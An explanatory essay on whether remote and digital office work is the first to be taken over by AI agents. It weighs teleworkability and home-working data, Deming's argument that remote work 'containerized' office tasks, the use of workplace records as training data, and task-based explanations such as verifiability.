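# Is the work that first became remote and digital also the first to be handed to AI agents?

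## What counts as remote work and as work done by agents

Remote work is paid work done away from the employer's premises. "Fully remote" employees always work this way, and "hybrid" employees do so on some days. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, rather than only answering questions. In 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic moved much office work onto video calls, shared documents, chat threads and tickets (written requests that sit in a shared queue until somebody handles them), and companies now hand some of the work in those queues to agents. Whether agents take over remote work first depends a good deal on what "remote" means.

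People use "remote" loosely for four kinds of work. Digital work is work in which the worker takes in and produces data on a computer. Teleworkable work is work a person could do from home, whether or not anyone does. A third kind is work that people actually do remotely today. The fourth is asynchronous and text-mediated work, which colleagues pass on in writing, so they need not be present at the same time. These properties overlap so much in ordinary office jobs that they are easy to mistake for one, but a few jobs have some of them without the others.

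| Job | Digital | Could be remote | Is remote | Asynchronous, in writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse clerk at a terminal | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Therapist on video | Only the channel | Yes | Yes | No |
| Developer closing tickets at home | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developer closing tickets at the office | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The warehouse clerk types all day but has to be on site with the pallets. The therapist can work from home, which was rare before the pandemic, as Barrero, Bloom and Davis noted in *The Evolution of Work from Home* (2023), but a session is live speech and can't be left in a queue until morning. The two developers do identical work in different places.

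Most jobs combine tasks that fall on different sides of these lines. A college professor has to be in the classroom to teach but can grade essays anywhere. Barrero and colleagues found that fully remote employees work mostly in IT support, payroll processing, telephone support and sales, and routine administration. Those jobs involve little teamwork, and employers can easily monitor the effort or judge the product.

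### Counting the jobs that people could do from home

The usual measure of teleworkability comes from *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020), which dates from the first months of the pandemic. Dingel and Neiman classified almost 1,000 occupations in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database built largely on surveys about what each job involves. They counted an occupation as teleworkable unless it met at least one of fifteen conditions. For example, an occupation is ruled out if the average respondent uses email less than once a month or spends most of the time walking or running, or if handling and moving objects is very important to the job. Weighted by employment, the teleworkable occupations account for 37% of US jobs and 46% of all US wages.

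Dingel and Neiman call their 37% figure an upper bound because their method excludes jobs that are impossible to do from home but not those that are merely hard to do there. The method also produces some odd results, classing couriers and childcare workers as able to work from home and telephone operators and travel agents as unable. These errors run in both directions, and when the two economists scored the occupations by hand, they got a similar ranking and a slightly lower count. Teachers affect the total more. Dingel and Neiman put 98% of America's 8.8 million teachers in the teleworkable group, which is reasonable because many schools were teaching remotely in spring 2020. Excluding them would lower the 37% by about six percentage points.

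Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, later repeated the exercise with automation in mind. Barnett defined remote work as work that a person can do entirely from home with digital tools, a computer and an internet connection, and used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to label every task in O*NET as remote or not. Barnett also checked a small random sample of the labels by hand. About 34% of tasks were labelled remote. But only about 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labelled remote, and 18% had all of their top three.

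Barnett's 34% is a share of tasks and Dingel and Neiman's 37% is a share of jobs, so their closeness is a coincidence. The 37% is better compared with Barnett's 13%, which is a share of occupations. These two figures differ for several reasons. Dingel and Neiman count an occupation as remote unless something disqualifies it, while Barnett excludes any occupation with an in-person task among its top five. Dingel and Neiman also weight occupations by employment, and Barnett does not. Barnett's own explanation is that the pandemic lowered people's standards for an adequate remote service, so that a class on video, for example, was acceptable when the alternative was no class.

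For automation the task count is the more useful of the two. Machines usually take over tasks, seldom whole occupations at a stroke, so 34% is a rough guide to how much of the listed work an agent could reach through a computer and 13% to how many occupations it could reach in full. If occupations have similar numbers of tasks, then more than half of the remote-capable tasks sit inside jobs that also need somebody on the spot. An agent that did every one of them would change a great many jobs and empty relatively few. (All this rests on one model's labels with a light check, so the second digit of each number means little.)

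Barnett thinks the remaining in-person tasks would not prevent large gains in output, and estimates that automating all remote tasks would double US output on pessimistic assumptions and raise it more than tenfold on the assumptions Barnett finds likelier. Part of the evidence is that US output fell only about 9% between late 2019 and spring 2020, although roughly a third of workers had moved home, which suggests that remote tasks can replace in-person ones quite easily. This evidence is weak because, as Barnett acknowledges, the same numbers are consistent with a large share of tasks having been remote-capable all along. The people who moved home also kept doing the work themselves, so the episode doesn't directly test what happens when AI takes it over.

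### How much work people do from home

Far fewer people work remotely than could. In *Remote Work Across Jobs, Companies and Space*, Hansen, Lambert and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to identify which of nearly 600 million online job advertisements from five English-speaking countries offer at least one remote day a week. In the US in 2025, the share of advertisements offering this averaged 16% in the occupations that Dingel and Neiman consider suitable for home working and 4% in the rest. Among the suitable occupations, it ranged from almost zero to 59%.

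Job advertisements understate remote work, since an employer may leave the matter to the interview. Even so, differences between employers are hard to attribute to technology. Barrero and colleagues report that in 2022 the share of carmakers' engineering postings that allowed some remote work was 45% at Honda, 23% at General Motors, 8% at Ford and zero at Tesla. Where the tasks permit remote work, whether to allow it is largely a management decision.

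The best-known count of home working comes from the Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes, a monthly online survey of US residents aged 20 to 64 with recent earnings. Its organisers count a day as worked from home if someone does at least six hours of paid work there. For years before 2020 they use time-use diaries, in which people record what they did over one day. Home working made up about 7% of paid workdays in 2019, 61.5% at the 2020 peak and 28% in June 2023. In July 2026 it was about 26%, according to Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *SWAA September 2026 Updates*. The share varies by a couple of points from month to month. For example, Barrero, Bloom and Davis (2026), in *Work from Home Rate*, put it at 24.5% in January 2026 and 26.9% in March.

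Many accounts say that 5% of workdays were remote before COVID. That figure comes from *Why Working From Home Will Stick* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2021), but the same economists have since moved to 7%. Analysts at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, accept 7% for the years before COVID but estimated only about 19% for 2023, and argued that the survey's organisers had overstated the increase by comparing surveys that do not match. Some of the disagreement is about definitions. *Measuring Work from Home* (Buckman, Barrero and colleagues, 2025) compared the leading US surveys and found headline rates from about 15% to more than 35%. When it restricted each survey to similar workers and counted the same thing, the 2024 range narrowed to between 18% and 28%. A quarter of workdays is a reasonable estimate, though it is probably toward the upper end of that range.

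The quarter of workdays done from home includes hybrid employees' remote days. Over the year to August 2026, Barrero and colleagues found that 12% of full-time employees were fully remote, 26% were hybrid and 62% were on site every day. Working from home was most common in finance, information and professional services. These figures cover only where people worked, so they do not show how much of their work colleagues passed to each other in writing.

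### The earlier argument about sending work abroad

Economists had a version of this debate, about offshoring, before anyone worried about agents. In *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (2007), Alan Blinder of Princeton examined how many American jobs might face competition from workers in India or China. He separated personal services, such as driving a taxi, which need physical presence or face-to-face contact, from impersonal services, such as data entry, which a provider can deliver electronically over long distances "with little or no degradation in quality". Blinder scored 817 occupations along this line, largely by judgement, and concluded that 22% to 29% of US jobs were or would become potentially offshorable within a decade or two. He declined to estimate how many would actually move abroad.

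Offshorable jobs and teleworkable jobs are related but different categories. Dingel and Neiman point out that textile jobs can move abroad but can't be done at home. College teaching can be done at home, but Blinder assumed it would not move abroad.

Blinder distinguished work that can be moved abroad from work that can be computerised. The two groups overlap quite a bit, because routine work is easier both to move abroad and to computerise. But Blinder also listed programming, editing and statistical analysis as work that could leave the country while still needing a great deal of human judgement. Language models now write code and edit prose, so the distinction is weaker for programming and editing.

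Richard Baldwin, a trade economist in Geneva, went further and treated the two threats as one event, which he named "globotics". *Globotics and macroeconomics* (Baldwin, 2022) describes "telemigrants", who sit in one country and work regularly in the offices of another, and "white-collar robots", software that automates office tasks. It argues that the same digital technologies bring both to service jobs at the same time. In *Globotics and telemigrants*, an interview with Nelson (2019) a year before the pandemic, Baldwin predicted that companies set up for telecommuting at home would soon notice that people overseas could do some of the tasks for less. The economist David Deming has since made much the same argument about remote work and AI, with an AI agent in place of the worker overseas.

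Even Baldwin uses two separate tests. He told RNZ (2019), New Zealand's public broadcaster, that future jobs will have to be more local, or telemigrants will do them, and more human, or AI will. The therapist on video passes the human test but fails the local one, while the warehouse clerk's typing passes the local test but fails the human one. Even when a job can be done from abroad, it will not necessarily move there. Baldwin and Dingel (2021), in *Telemigration and development*, estimated that work from abroad starts from so low a base that modest falls in cost would add only modestly to it. The obstacles they list include language, persuasion that depends on local culture, and time zones for tasks that people must do live. Time zones do not limit software, so the slow pace of telemigration is not enough to predict how fast agents will spread.

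### Exposure, adoption, and the difference between a chatbot and an agent

As with remote work, potential use of AI differs from actual use. AI exposure is an estimate of the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. AI adoption is actual use by a firm or worker, or a stand-in for it such as mentions of AI in job advertisements. An exposure score has the same strengths and faults as a teleworkability score because both are based on judgments about tasks rather than observations of workers. For example, lawyers in a highly exposed practice may never use AI.

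Barrero and colleagues report that the share of employed Americans who use generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) for their jobs has risen since December 2024. Among people working at least five days a week, the share is highest for hybrid workers and lowest for those fully on site. This is consistent with a link between remote work and AI use, but earnings follow the same pattern, so the difference may reflect well-paid desk jobs. If distance alone drove AI use, fully remote workers would probably use it most, but hybrid workers do. The survey's organisers add that their sample may lean toward people comfortable with technology.

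A question about "using generative AI" also covers both chatbots and agents. Suppose a customer asks for a refund. An employee with a chatbot pastes in the message, reads the draft reply, looks up the order, issues the refund in the billing system and closes the ticket. An agent with access to the same systems reads the ticket, finds the order, checks it against the refund policy, issues the refund, perhaps after a person approves it, writes to the customer and closes the ticket. The chatbot saves the employee some typing, while the agent takes over the steps between the request and the closed ticket, and needs logins, permissions and a written record of whatever it has to know.

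Using agents also changes how work is checked. With a chatbot, nothing happens until a person acts, so some human review is built in. With an agent, someone has to decide which actions a person will review, whether before or after they take effect, and who is responsible if nobody reviews them.

Whether remote work is the first to go to agents is three questions. The first is whether companies give agents the same tasks that people do remotely, or whether agents get digital, written tasks wherever people happen to do them. The second is whether going remote made agents cheaper for firms to bring in, as Gregor Schubert's study of firms tries to establish, or whether the same firms would have adopted AI anyway. The third is what is left for people, including which tasks agents fail to finish, whom employers still hire for entry-level jobs, and who reviews the agents' work and can stop them.

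## The case that remote work prepared office tasks for agents

David Deming makes the fullest case for this position in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, published in June 2026 in his newsletter, Forked Lightning. He was joining a debate about why employers hire fewer new graduates than they used to. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler had blamed remote work, others had blamed AI, and the press had treated the two as competing explanations. Deming thinks they "have worked in sequence - first remote work, then AI", and that each exploits a different weakness of entry-level office jobs.

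In Deming's account, an entry-level job at a bank or consulting firm combines routine work, such as building spreadsheets and preparing presentations, with an apprenticeship. New graduates are not much use at first, and the firm earns back what it spends on them when some become senior staff. In 2019 the consulting firm Deloitte trained nearly 10,000 graduates and 4,300 interns through a $300 million programme.

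Remote work damaged on-the-job training. Deming cites a study by Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais of software engineers at a Fortune 500 company. Engineers got more comments on their code when they sat near their colleagues, but colleagues in another building on the same campus were no more help than colleagues on Zoom. Senior engineers also wrote more code at home, because they spent less time teaching. Meanwhile, employers could recruit trained people from further away, which gave them less reason to train their own. Fewer than 4% of workers lived more than 50 miles from their workplace in 2019, while more than 12% of new hires do now, though the comparison is loose because the first figure covers all workers and the second only new ones.

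AI later took over some of the routine half of the job. Deming prefers to date its effects from May 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code, rather than from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because only 5.4% of US firms had adopted AI by early 2024.

Deming also thinks remote work made AI's part easier. When everyone went home, firms had to write down routines that people had kept in their heads, using customer service tickets, shared documents, Slack threads and pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code, which colleagues comment on in writing). Deming compares this to the shipping container. Dockers used to pack ships with crates and loose cargo, which took a lot of labour. In 1956 Malcolm McLean, who owned a trucking business, began shipping goods in metal boxes of equal size, which ports could move, stack and track with more and more machinery. In this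 comparison, writing down office tasks for remote work is like packing cargo into containers, and AI is like the crane that moves them.

The comparison with shipping containers is a good one, except that a port crane never has to open the container, while an office task can't be done without reading the request. A ticket standardises details such as who asked, when, and whether anyone has answered, but the request itself is still a person's free text. For years, ticketing software could sort and count tickets but not do the work in them. Language models can read the requests, so they matter more to the automation of office work than cranes do to shipping.

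Deming adds a theoretical reason to expect remote work and AI to reinforce each other. In a model by Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo, junior staff repay the cost of their training by doing routine work, and they are less able to repay it when AI does that work. Remote work makes the training more expensive. In the model each change makes the other more damaging, so a firm that already finds juniors expensive to teach remotely has more reason to give their tasks to software.

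### Earlier warnings about remote jobs

Nick Bloom, the Stanford economist who helps run the US survey of home working, connected remote work and AI before Deming did. He told a webinar in August 2023 that "If I were fully remote, you could replicate me with A.I." He expected AI to threaten call centres, data entry and payroll within three to five years (Thier, 2023, *WFH guru Nick Bloom says A.I. is already coming*). He thought the danger was greatest in countries such as India, the Philippines and Mexico, where many of these jobs are. He thought AI would probably make people who come into the office two or three days a week more productive.

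Fortune later changed the article's headline to make clear that Bloom was talking about fully remote, repetitive work. That claim is narrower than "remote jobs go first", and it makes the effect of remoteness harder to isolate, because data entry is also simple and easy to outsource. Bloom's reasons for thinking hybrid workers safe apply better to teachers. Bloom teaches in a classroom, where a clumsy robot would be a poor substitute, and said that ChatGPT lacks empathy. These reasons apply less to a hybrid accountant, who spends two days a week at the office working on the same spreadsheets.

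Matt Beane, who studies technology and work at the University of California, Santa Barbara, argued more broadly in July 2024 that physical presence was becoming the new dividing line in whom automation hurts, with people who have to turn up and use their bodies at less risk. Earlier waves of automation had hurt factory and clerical workers and mostly helped managers and professionals. The human resources association SHRM adapted his article, *GenAI Is Coming for Remote Workers First*, from Harvard Business Review.

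Beane gave three reasons to expect fast change. First, software companies were building generative AI into tools that people already used. Second, AI was becoming more autonomous. Beane reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic expected to deliver highly autonomous systems within three to six months, a forecast that was only a little early if Deming's date of May 2025 is right. Third, firms had "preconfigured themselves" for automation by concentrating digital tasks so that millions of people could work remotely.

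Beane expected some workers to lose their jobs but far more, perhaps a hundred million remote workers worldwide, to have their jobs change. Beane advised them to learn to supervise software agents. Some of the supporting numbers have proved inaccurate. Beane cited a forecast by Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, that 22% of the US workforce would be fully remote by 2025, nearly twice the share of full-time employees that Bloom's survey found to be fully remote in 2026.

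Beane warned people who work entirely remotely "or could" do so, which includes a developer who closes tickets at an office desk. Read this way, the warning is about tasks that can be done remotely, and it could come true even if nobody had worked from home. Remote work has a causal role only in the claim about firms preconfiguring themselves.

In 2013, Carl-Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated that computers could in principle automate 47% of US jobs. They revisited the estimate ten years later in *Generative AI and the future of work* (2024), an article for the Brown Journal of World Affairs. Introducing that work in *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets* (2023), Frey said that "if a task can be done remotely, it can also be potentially automated". He added that more transactional relationships are likelier to be automated, while long-standing ones that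 benefit from meeting in person would stay with humans. In *Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI* (2023), Frey and Osborne expected algorithms to take a growing part in online conversation, making in-person contact more valuable.

Frey and Osborne also expected companies to use generative AI first where mistakes do little harm, and Osborne's examples were customer service and warehouse automation. Warehouse work is far from remote, so for them the harm an error could do matters at least as much as whether the work can be done remotely. Their article described generative AI as "not yet an automation technology", because a person had to prompt it and then check and edit its output. That was fair for the chatbots of 2023, but agents now carry out the steps themselves. If the need for a person at every step held automation back, removing that need makes their point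 about remote tasks more pressing.

### A disputed invoice in 2019, 2021 and 2026

To illustrate what Deming's boxes might contain, suppose a supplier bills a company $6,000 for 120 chairs, but the delivery note lists only 100.

In 2019 the accounts clerk turns to the buyer at the next desk and asks why the invoice lists more chairs than have arrived. The buyer explains that this supplier always sends the last few boxes a week late, that it did the company a favour during a shortage, and that the clerk should pay for 100 chairs and ring Maria rather than the billing department. The clerk rings Maria, pays $5,000, and pays the other $1,000 when the boxes arrive. The accounting system holds an invoice, two delivery notes and two payments, but no explanation of why the clerk split the bill. A trainee across the aisle overhears the conversation and could handle the next late delivery.

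In 2021 the clerk and the buyer both work from home. The clerk opens a ticket, attaches the invoice, the order and the delivery note, and assigns it to the buyer. Three hours later the buyer types that this supplier ships in parts, so accounts should pay for what has arrived and hold the rest until the second delivery note. The clerk does so, labels the ticket "part delivery" and closes it. The ticket is now a written record of the question, the evidence, the rule, who decided and how long it took. A few hundred such tickets amount to a manual, though nobody set out to write one. But the buyer leaves out the favour and Maria, because typing takes longer than talking and the clerk hasn't asked, and the trainee, at home in another town, hears none of the exchange.

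In 2026 the company gives the queue to an agent. The agent compares the invoice with the order and the delivery note and finds the $1,000 gap. It then searches the closed tickets for this supplier, finds the rule, prepares a $5,000 payment for a person to approve, and writes to the supplier. Its log lists every document it opened and every step it took, far more than the ticket contained.

This time, the warehouse refused the 20 chairs because the legs were cracked, and the driver took them away. The delivery note looks the same as always. A buyer in the office might well have heard about the cracked legs at lunch, but the agent has only the precedent, so it holds the balance and waits for a second delivery that isn't coming. The person who approves the payment may never have settled a dispute like this and has little reason to question a tidy log.

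### What remote work may change about a task

Deming stresses the written record more than any other mechanism. Unlike the 2019 conversation, a written record lets an agent look up the rule while it works, and lets the company test the agent on old tickets, comparing its answers with what the clerk did, before it handles real payments.

Deming's direct evidence that the pandemic produced such records is thin, however. The essay's example is a 2020 letter to JP Morgan's shareholders about a "multi-year program to modernize our technology infrastructure", which describes the bank's plans but not how much unwritten knowledge anyone wrote down. Remote workers also moved many of their conversations to video calls, which leave no text unless somebody turns on transcription.

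A written hand-off also divides a job into parts, because people who can't interrupt each other have to agree where one person's part ends and the next begins. Once the buyer's part of a dispute consists of answering a ticket, the company can give that part to an agent without changing the clerk's work, and the clerk may not notice. In the 2019 office, the company would have had to redesign both jobs first. Deming uses "unbundled" mainly for the separation of routine work from apprenticeship, but single tasks are split up in the same way.

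Managers who can't see their staff may judge them by what they finish, and they can apply the same measure to an agent. There is some evidence for this in *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know*, an Associated Press story by Bussewitz (2026), which reported that thousands of employers monitor staff with technology that spread widely during the pandemic, some of which collects task completion rates. But the story's examples include two on-site jobs, at a clinic that timed a pharmacist's appointments and a warehouse that used scanners to check the pace of inspections. Some of the same tools also check presence, by tracking location or giving employers access to laptop cameras. Employers are clearly measuring more, but it is less clear whether remote work moved them from watching presence to counting output.

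Remote work may also prepare jobs for agents by changing the relationship between managers and employees who rarely meet. Frey's remark about transactional relationships suggests that a job reduced to exchanging messages is easier to automate, while Bloom's remark about being replicable suggests that a person whom colleagues know only through a screen is easier to imitate. A manager could also wrongly conclude that an agent can do a remote employee's job. For example, a buyer who answers tickets may spend half the morning on the phone keeping suppliers friendly, but the manager sees only the tickets. If this mistake is common, remote jobs would go to agents early, and some would return to people as companies discovered the work that nobody had written down. This is the most speculative of the mechanisms, and nobody in this debate has yet measured it.

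Outsourcing gives a task a price that a company can compare with the cost of an agent. A company that employs its own accounts clerk seldom knows what one disputed invoice costs. If it uses a contractor instead, it has to define a finished invoice, agree on how to check it, and pay perhaps $4 for each one. It can then switch to an agent when the contract ends without dismissing anybody. This fits Bloom's view that easily outsourced jobs are the most exposed, although the evidence Bloom offered in 2023 was one friend in the call centre industry, who said that chatbots were already reducing employment in Indonesia and India. Companies were sending call centre work to India long before the pandemic, so this mechanism depends less on the move to working from home than the others do.

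### Recorded work as training data

The last mechanism is that AI developers can use other firms' records of work to train or test agents, and since 2025 they have been willing to pay for those records.

The best-documented attempt was at Meta. In April 2026, Reuters reported on internal memos about the Model Capability Initiative, new software that would record US employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work applications and take occasional screenshots (published in Khaleej Times as *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data*, 2026). Meta's stated reason was that its models struggled with the way people use computers, including choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. A spokesperson said Meta would not use the data to assess performance.

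These recordings would add keystroke logs of the dozens of small actions between a request and its result, which closed tickets leave out. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, wrote to staff about a future in which agents "primarily do the work" and employees direct and review them. He also wanted agents to learn from the moments when people stepped in, so under this plan the reviewing would become training data too.

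Employees could not opt out of Meta's tracking programme at first, and more than 1,800 of them signed a petition to scrap it, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). They worried that it would capture passwords, immigration documents and card details, and some feared that they were helping to build their own replacements. In June Meta let them pause the tracking for up to 30 minutes at a time. Then an engineer discovered that people across the company could access the data, including private conversations. Meta suspended the programme that month (Stan, *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*, 2026). It was still suspended two months later, and Meta has not disclosed whether it ever trained a model on the recordings. The case is good evidence that a large developer wanted such data,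 but it does not show whether the data helped.

A second source is companies that have closed. SimpleClosure, a firm that helps start-ups wind down, now also helps them sell their Slack archives, emails and source code to AI developers after removing personal details. heise online's *Lucrative internal data*, citing Forbes, put the usual price at $10,000 to $100,000 per data set and the total at more than a million dollars for almost 100 data sets. If the total is not far above a million, most of the sales were near the bottom of that range. SimpleClosure's chief executive, who has a commercial interest in these sales, spoke of a "gold rush".

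Developers use the archives partly to build simulated workplaces, which the industry calls reinforcement learning gyms. Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives* described gyms where an agent repeatedly attempts an office task, such as planning a colleague's birthday celebration using realistic company data. The Information reported in 2025 that leaders at Anthropic had discussed spending up to $1 billion on such gyms, so the archives of failed start-ups are a small part of the budget. Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy objects that employers are selling messages written by identifiable people.

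OpenAI has instead asked contractors to upload real files from past and current jobs, together with the original requests, after removing confidential material, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, which followed a report in Wired. Much like a closed ticket, each upload pairs a request with the finished work, so a developer can give an agent the same job and compare the results. Wired described the purpose as evaluating models, so the files may be used for testing rather than training.

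None of this depends much on where people work. Meta's software would have recorded the same clicks in the office as at home. Remote work probably moved more conversations into Slack, which made old Slack archives more valuable, but the developers are buying records of digital work in general.

### What the argument predicts

The different mechanisms lead to different predictions, which makes the position easier to test. If written records matter most, firms that went remote in 2020 and 2021 should adopt AI sooner, whatever their policy is today. They would have moved their routines into tickets and threads during those years, and they keep those records and habits even if they later order everyone back to the office. Gregor Schubert's study, which Deming cites in support, tests roughly this prediction.

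If weak ties or outsourcing matter most, agents should take over jobs that are now fully remote before hybrid ones. Deming's argument about records does not imply this, because a hybrid team that runs on tickets leaves much the same records as a fully remote team. Many fully remote jobs are also repetitive, so if they go first, distance may not be the reason, and a fair comparison needs similar tasks on both sides. If two developers close identical tickets, one at home and one in the office, Bloom's argument implies that the one at home would be replaced sooner, while an argument based only on the task implies no difference.

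Deming expects the pressure on junior staff to spread to more senior office workers, which would make a fall in junior hiring an early stage of AI's effects. AI is naturally biased against the young only if it remains able to do a junior's work but not a manager's, and Deming doubts that this can last if AI keeps improving.

### Office work was already digital

The argument is weakest on its history, because much office work was digital before the pandemic. Software developers were using tickets and pull requests more than a decade earlier, and companies had customer databases well before that. Beane dates the concentration of digital tasks to "at least the advent of telephony" and describes how networked PCs turned clerical jobs into filling in forms and ticking boxes. According to a Forbes story excerpted in beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*, the transcription company cielo24 sold 13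 years of Slack messages, Jira tickets and emails when it closed. At least about half of that archive must predate the pandemic's shift to remote work.

Beane cites a 2020 McKinsey report on how quickly companies expanded remote work. Executives would have expected the change to need 454 days, but their companies managed it in 10.5. Beane reads this as a sign of how fast firms reorganised themselves for automation. But no company writes down its unwritten routines in ten and a half days, and it can send people home that fast only if most of the software and files are already in place. If the pandemic led firms to write down their routines, they must have done so later, over the months when people couldn't ask a colleague at the next desk.

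A more modest version of the argument is still plausible. Companies already had the tickets, but the move home also put the talk around them into writing, such as the buyer's rule about the supplier, which nobody typed in 2019. This would bring agents some years earlier to offices that had relied on talk, and would change little for software teams that already wrote everything down. However, a firm that was well organised in 2019 would have found it easier both to go remote and to adopt AI, so the two would be correlated even if remote work had no effect. To isolate the effect of remote work, an economist has to compare firms that were equally digital before the pandemic and differed only in how many of their people went home.

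## The case that the nature of the task decides, not where it is done

Remote work and AI may have reached the same occupations because they suit the same tasks. A person can do a task from home if it arrives and leaves as data, the instructions are in writing, and nobody else has to be in the room. An AI agent needs much the same conditions. On this view, remote work came first only because its tools were ready first. Video calls and shared documents worked well enough by 2020, while agents that could finish office tasks arrived around 2025. Similarly, bookkeepers adopted adding machines and later spreadsheets because both suited arithmetic, not because the first caused the second.

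Baldwin and Okubo start from Baldwin's "globotics" idea, that the same digital technology brings both telework and office automation. In a column for VoxEU, an economics website, they sort jobs into four groups by whether people could do them from home and whether software could do them. In their Japanese data, firms that invested in software for remote work also tended to invest in software for automation, and workers who expected more telework also expected more automation. The two economists call this evidence "far from definitive". The data would look the same whether remote work had led to automation or the nature of the tasks had led to both.

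Gregor Schubert argues that remote work pushed firms towards AI, but he treats as a serious rival explanation the possibility that the same kinds of task suit both. His *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) finds that occupations suited to home working also tend to be more exposed to generative AI. If the rival explanation is right, agents would have gone first to software, insurance claims and customer messages, and at about the same time, even if everyone had stayed at the office in 2020.

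### From stated rules to cheap checks

The idea that the task determines what machines take over is older than mass remote work. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) compared the computer to the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions punched on cards. Like the loom, a computer needed instructions that covered every case, so they called a task "routine" if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules. Much bookkeeping qualifies, but driving through city traffic does not, because drivers can't fully state the rules they follow. *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (Autor, 2014) names this problem after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote, "We can know more than we can tell." Economists call a task codifiable if somebody can state the rules for it.

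Their model of production has a simple form:

Output = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

R is routine labour, C is computer capital, N is non-routine labour, and β is a number between 0 and 1. The equation has no term for where people work. Because R and C are added together, computers can replace routine labour completely, and pay for routine work falls with the price of computing. N multiplies the rest, so cheaper computing makes non-routine work more valuable.

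The US data from 1960 to 1998 fit this model fairly well. The changes were small in the 1960s, but routine work began to decline in the 1970s, mostly in industries that computerised quickly. Computers took over tasks from bookkeepers, cashiers and telephone operators, most of whom worked on their employers' premises. So automation has reached office work before without that work first becoming remote, which is probably the best historical argument for this position.

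Codifiability is a weaker guide to what language models can do, because they learn from examples and don't need anyone to state the rules. In 2003, Autor and colleagues gave reading the handwriting on a personal cheque as an example of a task that was not routine by their definition, but software now reads handwriting easily. Written rules, such as a refund policy, still help an agent, but machines can now do some tasks without them.

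Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, has proposed a newer test. Somebody predicting the effects of computers on jobs in the 1980s, according to Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, should have looked at how easily people could specify a task. For AI, the better question is how easily they can verify the result. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, makes a similar claim about training: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Training works best when

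- everyone agrees on what a good answer is,
- checking an answer takes seconds,
- many checks can run at once,
- the check closely follows the quality of the answer, and
- answers can be ranked, not just passed or failed.

Wei, also an AI researcher, expects AI to solve every task that is easy to verify and possible to solve, though the second condition could exclude many tasks.

Code meets most of these conditions. If a website's calendar shows the wrong month, a developer can write a test, a short program that checks the month. An agent can then try thirty repairs, run the test after each, and show a person only the one that passes. That repair might still slow the page down, which this test would miss. Essays are much harder to check. Wei points out that verifying every fact in one can take longer than writing it.

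Being able to check results easily helps developers train an AI and customers use it. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) focus on use. They compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing gets cheaper, with the cost of verifying the result, which takes human time. In their view, chat, images and short pieces of code caught on first because people could check them in seconds.

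Catalini and colleagues also expect firms to deploy agents where the work is hard to check, since the firm keeps the savings while others bear part of the risk. If so, ease of checking is a better guide to where agents work well than to where companies use them. In the example of the disputed invoice, approving the payment took a few seconds, but finding out that the missing chairs weren't coming would have taken a call to the warehouse. A company could easily assume that work is easy to check because it is quick to approve.

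Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *The Delegation Divide*, applied similar criteria to whole occupations. They had two language models rate all 18,796 task descriptions in O*NET by how much of each task an agent could do. A task tends to rate highly if somebody can state it as a goal, its inputs and outputs are digital, and someone other than the worker may accept the result. For example, an agent with access to both systems can reconcile a bank statement with a ledger from start to finish. It can't complete a radiology report, because a licensed radiologist has to read the images and sign.

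One estimate is that agents could do at least part of the tasks that fill 35.2% of working time worldwide, but could completely take over only 2.5%. Full delegation is most common for tasks that take a person about 12 minutes, which fits the idea that agents need work in small, separable pieces.

Their ratings do not cleanly separate whether a task can be delegated from where it is done. The raters also recorded four barriers to delegation: physical presence, legal accountability, in-person trust, and access to systems or data. Physical presence and in-person trust would also stop a job from going remote, so some of the overlap between remote work and delegation comes from the definitions. Across occupations, the ratings correlate at 0.93 with an earlier measure of exposure to language models and at 0.69 with observed use of AI, which suggests that the nature of the task is a strong but imperfect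 predictor of use.

### How far the same occupations suit both

*Remote Work and AI*, a preliminary 2024 paper by the economist Guillermo Gallacher, directly measures the overlap between remote work and AI exposure across 646 US occupations. It uses Dingel and Neiman's yes-or-no classification of jobs that people could do from home, along with an AI exposure score that is based on the abilities each job requires and runs from about −2 to 2. Converted into probabilities, Gallacher's estimates imply that an occupation with a score of 0 has about a 24% chance of being teleworkable, and one with a score of 1 has about a 73% chance.

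Exposure doesn't distinguish between AI that helps a worker and AI that replaces one. Gallacher therefore added a measure of complementarity, or how likely AI is to help the worker in a given job, which runs from about 0.3 to 0.8. Among jobs with the same exposure, an increase of 0.1 in complementarity lowers the odds that a job is teleworkable by about a third, or by nearly half after adjusting for annual pay. Customer service is Gallacher's example of work that can be done remotely and that AI may fully automate. Surgery is an example of work that must be done in person and that AI can help with, for instance in planning operations.

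This result supports the task position better than overlap alone does, because it suggests that remote-capable jobs are easier to replace for reasons that existed before they went remote. But the complementarity score, which economists at the International Monetary Fund developed, is higher for jobs that involve face-to-face discussion and physical proximity, so in-person jobs score higher partly because of how the measure is built.

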